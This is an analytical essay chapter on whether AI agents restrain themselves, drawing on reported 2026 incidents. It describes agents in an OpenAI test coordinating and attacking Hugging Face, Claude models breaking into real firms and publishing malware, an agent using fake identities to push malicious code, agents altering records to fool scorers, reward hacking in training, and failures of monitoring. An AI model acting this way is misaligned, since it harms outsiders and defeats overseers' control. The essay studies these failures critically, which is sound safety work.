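### The attack on Hugging Face

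Events in the summer of 2026 tested a more modest kind of refusal. Nobody ordered the AI systems involved to attack an outsider. They saw that they could finish their task by crossing someone else's boundary, and they could have stopped there.

The largest incident began with a test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI was using to measure how well its AI agents could break into software. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program, and under its instructions any other approach would count as a failure. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 10 and 13 July, they gained control of parts of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

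Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how the agents came to do this. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove confidential details from their report. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts).

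The agents joined the attack mainly because many of them had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents had found a way to work out the correct answers without exploiting the specified weakness. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it, so they searched Hugging Face for information about how the scorer worked.

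The agents were wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, and an agent could have got full marks by submitting the answer it already had. The agents were tempted by the gain they expected, which is G in the inequality G > pL + m, but the actual gain was zero. A strong agent may therefore cross a boundary for no benefit because it has misjudged its situation, as some governments have misjudged what a war would bring them.

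Many agents acknowledged in their transcripts that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. This contradicts a suggestion by Fortune (2026) in July that the agents might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test, although they checked this closely in only 10 to 30 transcripts.

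Recognising that the attack crossed a boundary rarely stopped agents from joining it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing quickly took part. One agent observed that the attack was outside its scope, then gave its reasons for participating: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents did hold back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another had gained the ability to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it, for ethical reasons, but kept exploring with stolen credentials. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents for their consent. One of the others vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent obeyed.

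It is strange that agents breaking into a company worried about sending a polite email. Perhaps their training had given them a firmer rule against manipulating people than against breaking into computers. The veto still shows that ethical objections could change what these agents did. Their m was above zero, but for most it was too small or too narrow to protect Hugging Face.

### Loyalty among the agents

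The agents treated each other much better than they treated Hugging Face. Many shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks. Some ran experiments that risked ending their own chances of success so that others could learn from the results. One coordinator asked a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer did. When another agent hesitated to keep its promise to take part in such an experiment, a third told it that the information would save hundreds of others. The hesitant agent seems to have eventually agreed, partly because it thought this was fair.

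We can't be sure what, if anything, lay behind this language. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through a tool it provided, and it thinks they carried the habit over to the message board. But the pattern is familiar from human history. People can care sincerely about their own group, and make sacrifices for it, and still leave outsiders unprotected. This concern can even make an attack more effective, because the attackers trust one another.

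The attack counts against the hope that AI systems will restrain each other. The agents were supposed to be separate, but about 95% of those involved were copies of a single research model, and they began working together within hours of finding one another. They invented rules for doing so, such as holds, vetoes and ownership of shared tools. They respected one another's claims, at least some of the time, but ignored those of a company that had never agreed to take part. This resembles arrangements that both Hobbes and Hume described.

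No agent told a human what was happening. Automated searches of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. The agents gave reasons such as that reporting was not their task and that they saw nobody to report to, though they did not look for anyone. When human subordinates refuse, they often restrain a ruler because someone also warns the victims, the courts or the press. An agent that declines to take part without telling anyone does not protect the victims if hundreds of other agents carry on.

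The agents also tried hard to alter the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful tests of a way to do so. The purpose was almost always to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to escape notice by people. They caution that they had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and may have described the attackers too charitably.

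### When the agent thinks it is only a test

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a version of Anthropic's Claude model had broken into real organisations. In each of the six, the task was to break into a fictional system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests had left the connection open.

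The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs. The fictional company it was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real company's systems. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the systems were real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

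Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, it had reasoned correctly that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' date was 2026 and it didn't recognise some security certificates. The date and the certificates were genuine. It needed an email account to publish the package, so it tried several ways to get money for a phone number, then found a provider that didn't require one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise.

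The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then noticed that the computer it had entered belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. This is the clearest case of restraint in the three incidents, since nobody told the model to stop. The model was also the newest of the three, but Anthropic warns that three accidents are not a controlled comparison.

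The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, had a similar experience in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve difficult cyber security challenges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten of these attempts, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

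| Tests | Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI | Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic's review | Claude models | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

The last row doesn't show that Claude models are nearly always restrained, because Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and in most of them the model may never have come across a real target. AISI's agents, by contrast, had an open connection from the start. The five other models had no incidents in 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they are more restrained than GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of their runs had carried the same risk as Sol's, there would still have been about a 28% chance of seeing none.

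Most of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so its nine runs were not independent either. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

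AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave as their developers intend needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agents realised they were acting on real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

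### Whether a false belief excuses the agent

An AI that attacks a company it believes is imaginary may have nothing wrong with its ethics. This is a reasonable defence of the models' behaviour in the early part of Anthropic's three incidents. People the models had reason to trust had told them something false, and such tests normally include realistic details.

Mythos 5's belief that the internet was not real is a weaker defence of what it did next. A man who is 90% sure that a gun is a toy should still not fire it at a stranger. Mythos 5 had considered that the internet might be real and knew what would happen if it was, so it needed very good evidence to the contrary before going ahead. The evidence it accepted was poor, and it never reconsidered, even when strangers' computers began to install the package.

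Anthropic judged the incidents more harshly as it learned more. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment failures, based on a preliminary investigation. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model may interpret evidence so that it can keep believing what suits its task. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet for a narrow goal.

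Motivated reasoning is a common human way to get around a moral objection. The stronger party keeps its principle but changes its mind about whether the principle applies, as the Europeans in Hume's example did when they exaggerated their superiority over Native Americans. An agent that does this may sincerely believe that it has never violated the principle.

False beliefs can't explain Opus 4.7's behaviour in the two runs where it recognised that the systems were real and did not persuade itself that they were part of the exercise. They also can't explain the attack on Hugging Face, where agents wrote that they had no permission and carried on. The agents had some understanding of the boundary but gave the task more weight. The third Claude model's behaviour suggests that a correct belief can be enough to stop an agent, but only if the agent already cares whether the systems are real.

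For someone who wants to misuse an AI system, it matters less whether the system lacks ethics or is mistaken about the facts, since either could lead it to obey. A soldier in Leipzig could see the crowd in front of him, but an AI system has only the information it gets from its instructions and sensors. Whoever controls those could tell it that the crowd is simulated, so a ruler might get his orders carried out by a system that would have refused if it had accurate information. To guard against this, the system would have to treat doubtful cases as real, especially when someone who wants it to obey says they aren't.

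### What training rewards

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models should behave. But a model also learns from what its training rewards, which may conflict with those documents. Much of the training consists of tasks that a computer marks. If the marking has a flaw, a model can get a good mark by cheating, and the reward makes it more likely to cheat again.

OpenAI found that this had happened to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In one training task, an agent had to write a post that displayed a particular date and time, but the website gave it no way to set them. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time directly and received a good mark. OpenAI found that the model became more likely to probe systems outside its task in this way over part of its training. It had often learned that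 ignoring limits got the job done, though nobody had decided to teach it that other people's boundaries didn't matter.

Rewarding persistence had a similar effect. Developers want agents that keep working on hard problems, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the message board. An agent that gives up easily is less useful, but it is also less likely to break rules when it gets stuck.

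To test the effect of bad training, Anthropic further trained a large Claude model on 80 real tasks that it could pass by cheating. It then placed the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. According to Anthropic, the model would break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside organisations. To satisfy an automated marker, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. In the cyber security simulations, neither the model before this extra training nor several publicly available Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

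This is stronger evidence about causes than the accidents, because only the extra training separated the two versions. It shows that an AI's restraint can fail the test of changing values, since a developer can largely undo it without meaning to by rewarding the wrong solutions to ordinary tasks. The result also gives some reason for hope, because the developer can look for flawed tasks and remove them. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

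In all of these tests, the companies or AISI had also disabled a safeguard used for the public: classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous cyber activity. They did this to measure everything the models could do. The models in Anthropic's incidents still had their ordinary safety training. OpenAI later tested how often its models attacked systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level when the models received the instructions and software that customers get. Those instructions encourage an agent to stay within bounds and avoid harm.

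If this holds up, it is very good news for ordinary users, but it is less reassuring about coups. If a model behaves a hundred times better when its instructions remind it to, much of its restraint comes from the people who write the instructions, and a dictator would write different ones. The militiamen who stayed at home in Leipzig didn't need the government to remind them that shooting people was wrong, and an AI system that took their place would have to be equally independent of its owner.

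OpenAI also found that a second model reviewing an agent's actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Such a reviewer has no task of its own to finish, so it gains nothing from the action, unlike the paired robbers in Innsbruck. But the system's owner decides whether to use a reviewer, so it restrains the agent but not the owner.

### Whether developers keep to their own limits

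If an AI's refusal depends on its developer, people also need to know what restrains the developer. OpenAI's conduct in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack offers some evidence. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were already using a message board. The staff on call advised that the company did not need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused part of the system to fail. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents had built a new message board by the end of 8 July.

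Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood what the messages between agents meant. That may well be true, and it makes the episode look more like carelessness than the company knowingly breaking its own rules. But a company eager to get on with its tests has a reason to accept the least alarming explanation, and its staff may be as prone to motivated reasoning as Mythos 5.

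AISI acted faster once it knew, shutting down every run within an hour of the first alert. Having no product to sell may have made this easier. But AISI admits that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of giving increasingly capable agents an open connection.

Anthropic has accepted some delays for safety. In February, it threw away three days of training on one model after noticing signs of cheating. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and set aside more than 10% of those in use until they were fixed. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time. After the July incidents, it paused the riskier kinds of training and external cyber tests of unreleased models.

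By the spring, Anthropic was also producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors. Most of the paused work has since resumed. The company gave up days and weeks, so we can't infer what it would do if keeping to a limit meant losing its lead to a competitor. Similarly, the dictator games used small sums, so we can't infer from them what would happen with larger ones.

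Anthropic can slow its own work alone, but it says that slowing the whole industry requires coordination between companies and governments, with some way to check that everyone complies. It would like the industry to adopt such a system as soon as possible. Anthropic is thereby admitting that conscience in one company may not be enough, since a developer that pauses alone bears the whole loss and its rivals may carry on.

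For now, AI companies depend on people who can refuse. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a public letter in 2026 that called for more coordination on the pace of AI development. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and no one had to defy an order to do it. But a company whose best engineers object to a project may have to change it, as a general does when his troops won't march. The engineers will lose that influence if they build AI systems that can do their jobs, unless those systems would also refuse.
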